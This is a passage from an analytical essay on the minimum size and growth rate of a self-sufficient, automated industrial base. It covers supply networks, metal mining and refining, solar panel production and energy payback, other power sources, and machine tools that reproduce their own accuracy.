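Binder's calculation also assumes a closed economy, without imports or exports. American industry relies on imported parts and materials, so the model in effect assumes that the United States makes them all at home with American methods, even if no American plant can currently do so. To check that the results were not peculiar to the United States, Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using tables with only 45 sectors. Most of the doubling times fell between one and two years. They were 1.1 years for New Zealand, 1.3 for the United States, 1.4 for Japan and 1.8 for Germany.

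These results show that industrial economies have similar ratios of equipment to output, but not that each country could make its own equipment. New Zealand has no advanced chip industry and buys most of its heavy machinery abroad, so it would not double its industry in thirteen months if its borders closed. The method gives New Zealand a high growth rate because it assumes the country could make whatever it now imports.

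Counts of products and suppliers show how much detail the 398 sectors leave out. The Harmonized System, which customs offices around the world use to classify traded goods, has more than 5,000 categories, and a single category can cover hundreds of items. ASML, the Dutch company that makes every EUV lithography machine (the kind that prints the finest chip patterns), says one machine has more than 100,000 parts. Across its whole business, ASML buys from roughly 5,000 suppliers, which have suppliers of their own. These counts don't translate directly into the size of a closed loop, because one flexible plant might do the work of many small firms, and many products exist only because customers like choice.

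Records of which firms supply which can show where a failure would badly disrupt an economy. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Christian Diem and colleagues, 2022) used value-added tax data to map the suppliers and customers of more than 90,000 Hungarian firms. It then removed one firm at a time from a computer model and tracked how losses spread from firm to firm as customers without an essential input cut production and suppliers lost orders.

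In the model of Hungary's economy, most firm failures did little damage, but the failure of any one of 32 firms, about 0.035 per cent of the total, could disrupt roughly 23 per cent of national output. Size did not explain which firms were so critical, while their position in the supply network mattered a great deal. The model covers the short run, before customers have had time to find another supplier or redesign a product, so it overstates how much a missing supplier would hurt someone who could take their time building a closed loop. The result also doesn't imply that Hungary could do without the other firms, since the 32 matter only because so many others depend on them.

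Diem's team later compared a larger firm-level network of Hungary with the same data added up into industries. Shocks that looked identical in the industry totals caused very different losses depending on which firms they hit, and the industry version could substantially understate the damage. A planner using only input-output tables could therefore get the proportions of steel, machinery and electricity right and still leave out a plant that much of the rest depends on.

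## Mining and refining the materials

By weight, the industrial base would be mostly steel. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, lists 12.3 kilograms of iron alloys and 2.7 kilograms of other metals, including about a kilogram of copper, in a standard 15.8-kilogram server. The small remainder is far more varied. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Metals*, chips used twelve elements in 1980 and later used more than sixty.

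| Group | Examples | Main uses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk materials | Iron, aluminium, copper, silicon | Structures and machines, cables, motors, chips, solar panels | Mines and quarries of their own |
| By-product metals | Gallium, indium, cobalt | Power and communications chips, lasers, solder, cutting tools, some batteries | Ores of aluminium, zinc, copper and nickel |
| Rare earths | Neodymium, dysprosium | Magnets in motors | Ores that contain many rare earths mixed together |

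The loop would also need tin for solder, silver for most solar panels, and manganese, chromium and nickel for steel.

### From rock to metal

Iron ore is 30 to 65 per cent iron. After crushing, it goes into a blast furnace with limestone and coke, which is coal baked without air. The coke burns to carbon monoxide, which strips the oxygen from the ore, while the limestone melts together with the leftover rock and floats off as slag. A second furnace blows oxygen through the molten iron to burn out most of its carbon and make steel. The whole process takes roughly 20 gigajoules (GJ) of energy per tonne of steel and requires a coal mine, coke ovens, a limestone quarry, an oxygen plant and a steady supply of heat-resistant bricks.

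Aluminium comes from an ore called bauxite. Refineries dissolve it in hot caustic soda, filter out the waste, and crystallise and bake the rest into aluminium oxide (alumina). Smelters then dissolve the alumina in a molten fluoride salt and separate the metal with an electric current. Binder puts the electricity used in this last step at about 15 megawatt-hours (MWh) per tonne. The process also burns away roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon electrodes per tonne of metal, and smelters usually make these from oil-refinery coke and coal-tar pitch. An aluminium industry therefore needs salt to make the caustic soda, fluorspar to make the fluoride, and a source of carbon.

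Copper ore is much poorer. *Earth resources* (Skinner, 1979) describes a typical open pit where the ore contains 0.7 per cent copper and each tonne of it requires the removal of 2.5 tonnes of waste rock. Mills grind the ore to powder with steel balls and mix it with water and chemicals that make the copper minerals cling to air bubbles. The froth yields a concentrate of up to 30 per cent copper. A smelter burns off the sulphur and separates the iron, and electrolysis in sulphuric acid purifies the metal. If the mill recovers 80 per cent of the copper, one tonne of metal requires about 180 tonnes of ore and the removal of 450 tonnes of waste rock.

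Producing a tonne of copper takes 123 GJ of energy, including the fuel burned to generate electricity, according to Skinner's figures from the 1970s. Mining and concentrating the ore account for more than 60 per cent of that. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 166 GJ, counted the same way.

A shortage of one consumable can affect many metals. Plants use sulphuric acid, which is made from sulphur, to process copper, lithium, cobalt, nickel and rare earths. A July 2026 outlook from the International Energy Agency describes the effects of a conflict in the Middle East that closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries half the world's seaborne sulphur trade. China curbed its acid exports in May, and at some plants acid came to cost more than energy. An industrial base that smelted copper sulphides could make acid from the sulphur in the ore.

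### Poorer ore, then ordinary rock

Halving an ore's grade doubles the rock that a mine must dig and grind for each tonne of metal. The energy for smelting hardly changes, because the concentrate is much the same. Energy use per tonne at real mines has risen somewhat less than this rule predicts. *Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining* found that copper grades fell by about 25 per cent in ten years, so each tonne of copper required a third more ore. Energy use rose by 46 per cent and production by 30 per cent, so energy per tonne rose by only about 12 per cent.

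Grinding works only if the copper is in separate mineral grains. In ordinary rock, copper atoms are scattered inside silicate minerals, where they replace more common atoms. Skinner's rule of thumb is that most elements start to form separate minerals at a concentration of about 0.1 per cent. Below that, a plant would have to break down the silicates chemically to extract the metal. Skinner calls this jump in effort the mineralogical barrier and expects every metal that makes up less than 0.01 per cent of the Earth's crust to have one. Iron, aluminium, silicon, magnesium and titanium are common enough not to have this barrier.

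Skinner estimated the jump in energy use for copper by adapting calculations for extracting aluminium from clay. The poorest sulphide ore, at 0.1 per cent copper, would take 584 GJ per tonne of metal. Ordinary rock, at 0.01 per cent, would take about 56,000 GJ, nearly a hundred times as much. Producing the present 23 million tonnes a year from such rock would take about twice the world's current energy use. The estimate assigns all this energy to copper, although breaking down that much rock would also free aluminium and other metals the loop could use.

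Mined copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimated what larger economies would face if the copper in use grew in proportion to their size. The totals below are the 800 million tonnes of copper mined so far, scaled up in that proportion.

| Size of economy | Total copper mined (million tonnes) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Mining equipment per tonne of copper, relative to today |
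|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.35 |
| Five times | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2 |
| Ten times | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The last row is doubtful. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a yearly summary from the US Geological Survey, estimates that 5 billion tonnes of copper were still in the ground as of 2015, including 3.5 billion in undiscovered deposits. A tenfold economy would need another 7.2 billion tonnes. Binder also expects the smooth trend to break down at about this point.

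Ore grades limit how far a self-sufficient industrial base could grow and where it could settle, but they have little effect on its minimum size. Known copper reserves of 980 million tonnes would last the present economy more than forty years, and an economy a hundredth of the size more than four thousand.

Growth could also continue with less copper if aluminium replaced some of it. Aluminium conducts 61 per cent as well as copper for the same thickness, but has a third of the density. An aluminium cable therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, and weighs half as much. Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy. AI hardware could use less copper too, because nearly all the copper in an A100 is in the heatsink, which can be aluminium if there is room for a bulkier one.

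### Metals that come with other metals

Gallium is about twice as common in the crust as lead, but it almost never forms its own minerals because its atoms are close enough in size to aluminium's to replace them in aluminium minerals. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), another of the Survey's summaries, gives the average gallium content of bauxite as 50 parts per million. At that concentration, the roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite mined each year would contain about 22,500 tonnes of gallium. The world produced 900 tonnes in 2025, or 4 per cent of that.

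To get gallium, the loop would need an alumina refinery with extra equipment to take it out of the caustic soda, rather than a gallium mine. *Indium* (Crangle, 2026) reports that producers get indium mostly from zinc ore, which contains at most about 100 parts per million of indium. Most cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines. Since the loop needs aluminium and copper anyway, gallium and cobalt mainly add steps to plants it would already have, while indium adds a zinc smelter.

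In a market, the supply of a by-product follows demand for the main metal, because nobody opens a large copper mine just to get more cobalt. A machine-run base could instead mine for the by-product and stockpile or discard the rest.

Binder suggests doing this with the rare earths, which occur together in fixed proportions. Dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, makes up so little of the mixture that a mine must process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare-earth material for each tonne of dysprosium. The elements are also so chemically similar that separating them takes hundreds of repeated steps. Motors can be built without rare earths, but they perform less well.

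### How small a smelter can be

Small batches of molten steel cool faster than large ones because they have more surface area for their volume. A batch a tenth as wide, long and deep cools about ten times as fast. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a proposal for a small workshop that copies itself, Carl Feynman guesses, without having done a calculation, that a steel mill should melt at least a cubic metre at a time, or about seven tonnes. Foundries can melt much smaller batches, of a few kilograms, in electric induction furnaces, but they use more energy per kilogram.

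Blast furnaces are harder to shrink because they have to stay hot throughout a tall column of ore and coke. Modern ones can make 10,000 tonnes of iron a day and run for years without stopping. But early charcoal-fired furnaces made only about a tonne a day, so even this process has worked on a small scale.

Feynman proposes a different route, in which hot hydrogen removes the oxygen from the ore and leaves a solid iron sponge. An electric furnace then melts the sponge. The reaction uses 54 kilograms of hydrogen per tonne of iron, and making it by splitting water takes about 2.7 MWh of electricity. Heating and melting bring the total to roughly 3.5 MWh. This route removes the need for coke ovens but adds electrolysers, the machines that split the water. If the furnace melts the metal with an electric arc, it also needs graphite electrodes. Arc furnaces often melt about 100 tonnes at a time,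 but some hold only a few tonnes.

An aluminium smelter consists of many identical cells, each making up to a few tonnes a day, so a small smelter would have fewer cells. The electric current keeps each cell hot, and a very small cell would lose much of that heat. Even so, the first commercial plant to use this process opened in Pittsburgh in 1888 and made less than 25 kilograms a day. *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026) describes a new smelter in Indonesia that will make 500,000 tonnes a year.

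Plants are this large mostly because larger plants cost less per tonne to build and run. Competition now makes small plants even harder to justify. The IEA reports that the benchmark fee for smelting copper fell to zero in 2026, so smelters increasingly depend on selling by-products. An industrial base without people would not have to make a profit, so it could use small plants that need more energy and equipment per tonne. But it would still need one plant of every kind, including some that would supply only a few kilograms a year.

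### Refining in very few places

The IEA calculates that the top refining country for each of the main energy minerals, excluding rare earths, had an average share of 72 per cent in 2025, up from 70 per cent in 2023. For most of these minerals, that country is China. According to the Survey, China made 99 per cent of the world's newly produced gallium, 70 per cent of its indium and 61 per cent of its aluminium in 2025. It refined 48 per cent of the world's copper but mined only 8 per cent.

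China also comes closest of any country to having every material. In 2023, it produced 74 of the 77 mineral commodities counted in USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). But its copper refineries depend on foreign ore for most of their supply.

In April 2025 China, the dominant supplier, restricted exports of seven rare earths, and some carmakers elsewhere had to cut or pause production. Gallium, dysprosium and terbium now cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. China introduced a second, wider set of rare-earth controls in October 2025 but soon suspended it, and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium to the United States until 27 January, though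 not for military uses, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

Cost and experience explain this concentration more than geology does. The IEA finds that building a refinery outside the dominant country costs from 20 per cent to over 150 per cent more. Specialised equipment is also scarce. For example, only one or two companies supply the equipment for refining gallium to very high purity. A loop would have to reproduce this equipment and the skills to run it.

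Until then, it could draw on a stockpile. The minor metals are well suited to stockpiling because industry uses so little of them. The world produces 900 tonnes of gallium a year, which would fill only about 150 cubic metres.

### Scrap as ore

A base could also recover metal from what people have already built. Even half of all the copper ever mined would equal about 17 years of mining at the present rate. Binder assumes that nearly all of it is still in use, which is probably too high because some has gone to landfill. Much of it is in wiring and pipes. Flanagan reports that buildings take 42 per cent of the copper Americans use, electrical and electronic products 23 per cent, and transport 18 per cent. The server described earlier is about 6 per cent copper, more than ten times as rich as today's ore. Scrap aluminium is even more attractive, because melting it takes about a twentieth of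 the energy of making new metal.

Very little of this stock is recycled each year. In 2025 the United States recovered 160,000 tonnes of copper from discarded products, about 7 per cent of the copper it used. One reason is that buildings and cables last for decades. A base without people could tear them down sooner, but it would have to collect and sort the metal. Sorting matters because steelmaking does not remove copper. Copper from motors and wiring melted down with a car's body can make the steel crack during hot rolling.

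Electronics are the hardest to take apart. *Dismantle and Dissolve, (Re)build, Remix* (2026) describes an attempt to dismantle graphics cards in a home workshop. Three hours in warm caustic soda dissolved the varnish on a circuit board, after which the group could peel off copper layers by hand. Simple methods recovered aluminium, iron and copper from the outer parts, but not the gold or the metals in the smallest components, which lie in extremely thin layers.

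Industrial smelters recover gold, silver and palladium from old circuit boards. Other elements are too dilute to recover or end up in the slag. Schnebele reports that the United States recycles gallium from factory offcuts but none from discarded products. A base surrounded by old electronics would have plenty of copper, but with present methods it would still need gallium from bauxite or a stockpile.

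## Solar panels and the energy loop

Smelters, ore mills and data centres use a lot of electricity, so the loop has to include a power source that machines can build and replace. Solar panels are the usual candidate. They need no fuel, have no moving parts except the motors on sun-tracking mounts, and can be added a few at a time. Axios' *How the AI boom could help ward off a solar slump* (2026) reports that solar is the fastest-growing source of electricity in the United States, where it met 61 per cent of the growth in demand in 2025.

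The difficult part of solar power is making the panels. They are semiconductor devices, and their production starts with some of the same steps as chip production.

### From quartz to panel

About 98 per cent of panels use crystalline silicon, according to ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's technology roadmap. The table shows how factories make these panels, with rough electricity figures per square metre of panel.

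| Stage | Main equipment | Other inputs | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz to crude silicon | Arc furnace | Carbon, graphite electrodes | 6 |
| Crude silicon to polysilicon | Reactors, distillation columns | Hydrogen, chlorine | 25 |
| Polysilicon to ingot | Crystal puller | Quartz crucibles, graphite parts, argon | 14 |
| Ingot to wafer | Wire saw | Diamond-coated wire | 5 |
| Wafer to cell | Furnaces, coating machines, screen printers | Silane, acids, alkalis, silver paste | 18 |
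| Cell to module | Soldering machines, vacuum laminator | Glass, sealing film, copper ribbon, aluminium frame | 10 |

IEA PVPS's *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems 2026* (2026), a survey by a research programme of the International Energy Agency, describes two ways to purify the crude silicon from the arc furnace, which is 98 to 99 per cent pure. In the older method, a chemical plant turns the silicon into trichlorosilane, purifies that compound, and passes its vapour over silicon rods heated to between 1,050 and 1,150 °C, where very pure silicon builds up. The newer method grows grains of silicon from silane gas at 600 to 700 °C and generally uses less energy. ITRPV puts the newer method's market share at about 15 per cent. Chips need purer silicon than solar panels do.

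The next plant grows a crystal the same way as for chips, trims it to a block and saws the block into wafers about 130 micrometres thick. The saw turns about 49 micrometres of silicon into dust for each wafer, which adds up to more than a quarter of the block. The dust must be purified before it can be reused. The offcuts from trimming are still pure, and Matthias Stucki, who worked on the survey, told pv magazine that manufacturers now put clearly more of them back into new crystals (*IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments*, 2026). A square metre of wafer takes roughly 0.42 kilograms of silicon block, compared with 0.6 kilograms in older figures from the Global Electronics Council (2024), which are also the source of the table's value for cells.

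Cell factories etch the wafer so it reflects less light, then add traces of other elements to create the electric field that drives the current. They coat both faces and print fine lines of silver paste to collect the current. Module factories solder the cells into strings, sandwich them between sheets of glass with a polymer sealing film, and press the stack in a vacuum at 150 to 200 °C.

A panel is mostly glass by weight. The dimensions of one 595-watt panel in the survey imply about 26 kilograms of glass and 0.7 kilograms of silicon. Making the glass and the frame adds perhaps 45 kWh per square metre to the table's total of 78, for a sum of about 123. In a sunny place, a square metre of panel generates about 400 kWh a year, so it generates that much energy in roughly four months.

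Some inputs are easy to replace. Steel can support a panel instead of aluminium, and copper can replace most of the silver. PV Tech's *Fraunhofer ISE unveils new HJT cell using ‘one-tenth’ of silver* describes laboratory cells that used 1.4 milligrams of silver per watt and were more efficient than otherwise similar cells with silver contacts. The crucibles and sealing film are harder to avoid. Crucibles wear out and need pure quartz, while the film normally comes from the petrochemical industry. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics supply chains* lists separate supply chains for solder, wiring and factory equipment. The factories need ultrapure water, nitrogen, compressed dry air, chillers and wastewater treatment.

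### Skipping the wafer

Thin-film panels avoid most of these stages. First Solar, the American company that makes more than 90 per cent of cadmium telluride panels, vaporises cadmium telluride powder and lets it settle on glass at 500 to 600 °C. Lasers divide the film into cells, and other machines add electrical contacts and seal the film under a second sheet of glass. One factory can therefore turn glass into finished panels without a crystal puller or a wafer saw.

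Cadmium telluride panels convert about 18.5 per cent of sunlight into electricity, compared with 23.2 per cent for the main silicon type. *Embodied energy and carbon from the manufacture of cadmium telluride and silicon* (2022) found that thin films could markedly reduce the carbon emitted in making panels. Their drawback is that they need cadmium, a by-product of zinc production, and tellurium, a by-product of copper production, both at least 99.9999 per cent pure. A small base could stockpile them, since the film is only a few micrometres thick.

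The base could also use less perfect silicon. Manufacturers used to cast silicon in blocks of many crystals, which is simpler than pulling a single crystal, but IEA PVPS reports that such panels have disappeared from the market. ITRPV also finds no significant market for silicon purified by more direct methods. Both methods lost out on cost and efficiency, but market competition matters less to a base that sells nothing. A panel with half the efficiency would still need twice the area, and so twice the glass, mounting steel and cable.

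### Inverters, cables and the night

Panels produce direct current, while most industrial motors and power grids use alternating current. An inverter converts one to the other using power transistors, controlled by chips, that switch the current on and off thousands of times a second. A solar farm therefore depends on the chip industry even if its panels come from a simple factory. Some of the heaviest users of electricity, including aluminium smelters and electrolysers, run on direct current and could do without the inverter, though they would still need equipment to control the voltage.

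The farm also needs mounts, cables and transformers. IEA PVPS's model of a 10-megawatt farm has four large transformers, each with windings in a tank of oil.

The base also needs power at night. Mines can stop at sunset, but an aluminium cell freezes if it goes without power for too long, and glass furnaces have to stay hot for years. Woodwell Climate's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power* models a grid with 90 per cent solar and 10 per cent hydropower, whose batteries hold half of a day's solar output. A base could use fewer batteries by working only in daylight, but its machines would then be idle more than half the time, so it would need more of them to make the same amount.

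### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to return the energy used to make it. Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) puts it at about one year for solar systems that last about twenty. For large solar farms in the United States, *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (2024) gives 0.5 to 1.2 years, with a benchmark of 0.6. Payback times were much longer in 1999, when *Energy Payback*, from the American government laboratory NLR, gave four years for rooftop systems with the silicon panels of the time. Manufacturers have since made cells more efficient and wafers thinner. The amount of silicon in cells fell by 86 per cent between 2004 and 2023, according to PV Tech's *European solar boasts low carbon footprint and falling material requirements*.

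Published figures can make solar look better than it would be in a closed loop, because many of them count each unit of electricity as the fuel a power station would burn to produce it. Suppose a panel takes 300 kWh of electricity and 300 kWh of heat to make, and generates 600 kWh of electricity a year. If one unit of electricity counts as three of fuel, the panel takes the equivalent of 1,200 kWh of fuel to make and generates the equivalent of 1,800 kWh a year, so it makes up the energy in eight months. If the base has no fuel and makes the heat with electricity, the panel takes 600 kWh to make and needs a full year to generate that much. The usual figures also leave out the energy needed to make robots and computers to replace the workers.

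### How fast a solar fleet can copy itself

Payback time limits how fast a base can grow on its own power. Let P be the energy its power system delivers in a year, and T the payback time of the whole system, including storage and cables. If the base spends a share f of its energy on building more supply, it has fP to spend each year. Each additional unit of yearly output costs T units of energy, so the base adds fP/T. If the system lasts L years, about P/L wears out each year. Dividing the difference by P gives the growth rate:

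g = f/T − 1/L

With f = 0.3, T = 1 year and L = 30 years, g is 0.3 − 0.033, or about 0.27 a year, and supply doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2/0.27). The formula slightly underestimates growth for a young fleet, in which few panels are old enough to fail. If every panel lasted exactly thirty years, the doubling time would be about 2.3 years.

If a base stays the same size, g is zero and f equals T/L, so it would use only 3.3 per cent of its energy to replace its power supply. Energy therefore limits how fast a loop can grow much more than how small it can be.

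The world's solar fleet is growing at almost the rate in the example. According to ITRPV, installed capacity rose 31 per cent, from 2,176 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 2,844 at the end of 2025. If panels have a payback time of one year, making the added ones took energy equal to a little over a quarter of the fleet's output. Most of that energy came from sources other than solar panels, however. Of the 83 factories behind IEA PVPS's silicon data, 82 are in China, where coal still generates more than half of the electricity.

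Storage lengthens T because batteries take energy to make and lose some of the energy that passes through them. A solar farm that generates one kilowatt on average, or 24 kWh a day, might have a 12 kWh battery. If making the battery takes 300 kWh per kWh of capacity, a plausible figure for lithium-ion, the whole battery takes 3,600 kWh, or about 0.4 years of the farm's output. If half of the output passes through the battery and a tenth of that is lost, the farm delivers 95 per cent of what it generates. T rises from 1 to 1.4/0.95, or about 1.5 years, and the doubling time rises from 2.6 to 4.2 years. Batteries also tend to wear out before panels do, which slows growth further.

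Freitas and Merkle recount a calculation that shows the appeal of exponential growth. In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. A factory that made only cells would need 6,000 years, but one that also copied itself would need less than 20.

### Solar breeders

Several groups have tried to use solar power to make more solar panels. In the early 1980s the American company Solarex built a "solar breeder" in Frederick, Maryland. It was a panel factory with a 200-kilowatt array on its roof. Even if panels took four years to generate the energy used to make them, the figure NLR later gave, the array could supply the energy for only about 50 kilowatts of new panels a year. Solarex also needed workers, machines and purified silicon from elsewhere, so the breeder closed only part of the energy loop.

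Japanese and Algerian researchers proposed the Sahara Solar Breeder around 2010. Its first plant would turn desert sand into silicon and solar panels, and the panels would power more plants. The project aimed to supply half of the world's electricity by 2050. It led to research on making silicon from desert sand, but nobody built a breeder factory. Lackner and Wendt's desert machines and NASA's lunar factory, with its canopy of solar cells, also remained designs.

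Blue Origin, the American space company, has gone further with the materials, announcing in 2023 that it had made solar cells from simulated lunar soil. Its reactor melts the soil at about 1,600 °C and passes a current through it to separate out iron, silicon and aluminium, which also releases oxygen. The company reported silicon more than 99.999 per cent pure, and it makes the protective glass from the by-products. This matters for closure because the process needs no chlorine chemistry and one reactor yields several of a panel's materials. But the reactor and the machines that turn silicon into cells still came from ordinary industry.

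None of these projects set out to remove the workers. Commercial panel factories have come closer to doing so, because they could not handle so many fragile wafers by hand. A factory that makes five gigawatts of 595-watt panels a year finishes one about every four seconds. Workers mainly keep the machines supplied, repair them and deal with faults, but the factories still employ many people. First Solar's factory in Alabama, which opened in 2024, can make 3.5 gigawatts a year and employs more than 800 people. IEA PVPS's model of a modern five-gigawatt site still includes offices and car parks.

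Robots have also begun to install panels. The American power company AES has a machine called Maximo that lifts panels into place on large solar farms. In 2025 a robot from the Chinese company Leapting worked alongside a crew at the Culcairn solar farm in Australia and mounted nearly 10,000 panels, about six of the project's 350 megawatts. Solar farms suit robots because the same few movements repeat across flat, open ground. Wiring, inspection and repairs are more varied, and people still do most of that work.

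### Energy as the slowest sector

Binder has calculated a payback time for every sector of the American economy, using the same input-output tables as in the growth estimates. A sector's payback time is how long it takes to make the amount of its own product needed, directly or indirectly, to copy its equipment. Steelworks need steel, for example, and so do the factories that make their machinery. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed the inverse of its longest payback time.

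In the version below, robots replace workers and plants run around the clock with realistic stoppages. In the second column, electricity replaces fossil fuels, and large solar farms supply all of the electricity.

| | Present energy sources | All electric, from solar |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time: electricity generation | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Payback time: oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
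| Payback time: machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Payback time: iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 17 months |

Energy production limits growth more than any other sector in both columns, and the limit is much tighter with solar. A gas-fired power station takes little energy to build compared with what it generates, because most of the energy input comes later, as fuel. Solar panels need nearly all of their energy input before they generate any electricity. Binder finds that even free energy would raise the growth rate in the first column only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

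An earlier comparison in the series replaced the whole grid with one source at a time. Fossil fuels ranked ahead of both nuclear power and solar with storage, even after allowing for poorer deposits, though expected cost reductions would narrow the gap. The solar case included only four hours of storage. A reader called that far too little and Binder agreed, so the comparison probably overstates how well solar would do.

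Fossil fuels could not support that growth for long. Binder estimates that building a second economy's worth of equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of about 1,500 billion that remain recoverable. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Solar could also repay the energy used to build it much faster if panels did not have to last. Binder has designed a panel that only needs to work for a year. It is a plastic film that unrolls across the ground and is held down by steel staples. It absorbs light with a very thin layer of perovskites, a family of crystals. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, against nearly 14 kilograms for one of First Solar's panels. Batteries that turn iron ore into iron and let it rust again would store the energy.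 With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the whole system would repay its energy in about ten days. Counting the factories and their construction time, it could double in about sixteen days.

In this design, storage lengthens the payback time from 1.7 to 4.3 days if the factories are next to the panels. But if they are 1,000 kilometres away, storage shortens it from 12.3 to 10.4 days, because a power line that runs day and night needs less metal than one sized for the midday peak.

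The 16-day figure depends on parts that nobody yet makes at scale, including the panels. One battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design requires it to last a year. The design would also add iodine, caesium and other materials to the loop. A more cautious version assumes that the factories and their suppliers need as much equipment as they do today. It doubles in 32 days, but it assumes the same new panels and batteries.

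### What other power sources would add

A solar-powered base can grow almost anywhere with sunlight, but how small a base can be depends more on the new kinds of industrial plant and parts that its energy source requires.

| Source | Main additions to the loop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | Cell and glass factories, inverters, storage | Night and winter |
| Wind | Large blades, towers and bearings, cranes, storage | Calm weather, maintenance at height |
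| Hydro | Turbines, gates, dams or channels | Suitable rivers |
| Gas | Wells, pipelines, engines or turbines | Fuel supply |
| Nuclear | Uranium processing, fuel factories, reactor vessels | Size and construction time |

Hydropower probably adds the least to the industrial base. A generator is much the same machine as an electric motor, which the loop must make anyway, and the turbine is a shaped piece of metal on a shaft. Engineers built hydroelectric plants in the 1880s, long before semiconductors. A river with a steady flow also supplies power at night, which removes most of the need for storage. Binder sets hydro and wind aside because there are too few good sites for a much larger economy, but one suitable river could power a small base.

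Wind turbines also use mostly steel, copper and machined parts, and small ones need no giant blades or cranes. But their bearings and gears wear, and modern designs use power electronics much as solar farms do.

Gas power would add wells, compressors and pipes to the industrial base, and all of them must keep working. The most efficient gas turbines also need nickel-alloy blades that few companies can cast, though piston engines would avoid that. Coal might add less than gas if the base already mined it for steelmaking, since a boiler and steam turbine are easier to make than a modern gas turbine.

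A large nuclear reactor uses only about 20 to 25 tonnes of fuel a year, so a base could store enough for decades. Making more fuel would be much harder. Most reactors need enriched uranium, which is usually produced with large numbers of very fast centrifuges, and those that run on natural uranium mostly need heavy water, which has to be made in a separate plant. The reactor would also be hard to replace, because it needs thick steel vessels or precise pressure tubes.

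Solar compares better once the loop makes its own chips, because the loop will already have furnaces for silicon, crystal pullers and wafer saws. A base could start beside a river and add solar panels when it needed more power than the river could supply. By then it might have the silicon industry to make them.

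## Machine tools that can make machine tools

Crystal pullers, water turbines and ore crushers all contain shafts, screws, bearings and flat surfaces that have to fit together accurately. Machine tools cut these shapes from metal. They also cut the parts of other machine tools, so an industrial base needs them before it can have much else. Even a base with a hundred crushers needs a good lathe to replace a worn shaft in one of them.

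In 1980, the NASA consultant William Bradley asked whether a machine shop could copy itself. In a report that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he described what each machine contributes. A lathe spins the metal against a cutting tool to make round shapes and screw threads. A jig borer holds the metal still and drills holes in exact positions. A milling machine moves the metal slowly past a spinning cutter to make flat faces and grooves. Most parts of a lathe have one of these shapes.

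Bradley thought a single machine with an adjustable table might do all three jobs. It could cut its own tools from soft carbon steel, and a simpler machine with a small furnace and a grinding wheel would harden and sharpen them. Copying itself would use only a tiny part of the shop's capabilities. With different instructions, the shop could also make equipment for processing minerals or generating power.

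### Getting accuracy from inaccurate tools

Machine tools pass on their errors to the parts they make. A lathe cuts threads by moving the tool along a long lead screw, and if that screw is slightly too coarse, so is every screw the lathe makes. The screw-cutting lathe that Henry Maudslay built in London around 1800 could transfer only the accuracy already built into it, according to *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*. If each generation of machines had errors a tenth larger than the last, the errors would double in about seven generations, and eventually the parts would not fit. An industrial base that makes its own machine tools therefore needs ways to make parts more accurate than the tools used to make them.

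One way is to produce flat surfaces from three rough ones. Rubbing two metal plates together with abrasive between them wears down the high spots until the plates fit, but they may fit because one bulges and the other is hollow. A third plate exposes this. Let a, b and c be how far each plate bulges, with a hollow counting as negative. Two plates fit only if their bulges cancel, so if every pair fits:

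a + b = 0, b + c = 0, a + c = 0

The first two equations make a equal to c, and the third then makes both of them zero, so all three plates are flat.

In practice this takes several rounds. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) describes a cycle that starts by rubbing the first two plates together and then fitting the third to the first. The second and third plates now have the same error, so rubbing them together removes some of it. Plates with a twist, where two opposite corners are high and the other two low, can still fit in every pairing. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* (Ash) shows that turning one plate by 90 degrees reveals the twist, because high corners then meet high corners.

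Maudslay's surfaces were accurate to a thousandth of an inch (0.025 millimetres), according to the Linda Hall Library. Joseph Whitworth, who had trained in Maudslay's workshop, later made surfaces a hundred times flatter. The work needed only iron plates, abrasive, a hand scraper and a dye to show the high spots.

Accurate screws were harder to make than flat surfaces because length, unlike flatness, has to be checked against a standard. Holtzapffel, in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, describes how Maudslay sometimes linked the tool to two lead screws so that it moved by the average of the two. After many such experiments, Maudslay had a brass screw about seven feet long whose total length was off by less than a sixteenth of an inch (1.6 millimetres).

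A lever could correct even an error in the lathe's own screw, so that the lathe cut a more accurate screw than the one driving it. As the screw carried the tool along, the lever's long arm followed a slightly tilted bar, and its short arm, a tenth as long, pushed the tool back. If the bar was five-eighths of an inch out of line over its whole length, the tool moved back one-sixteenth of an inch.

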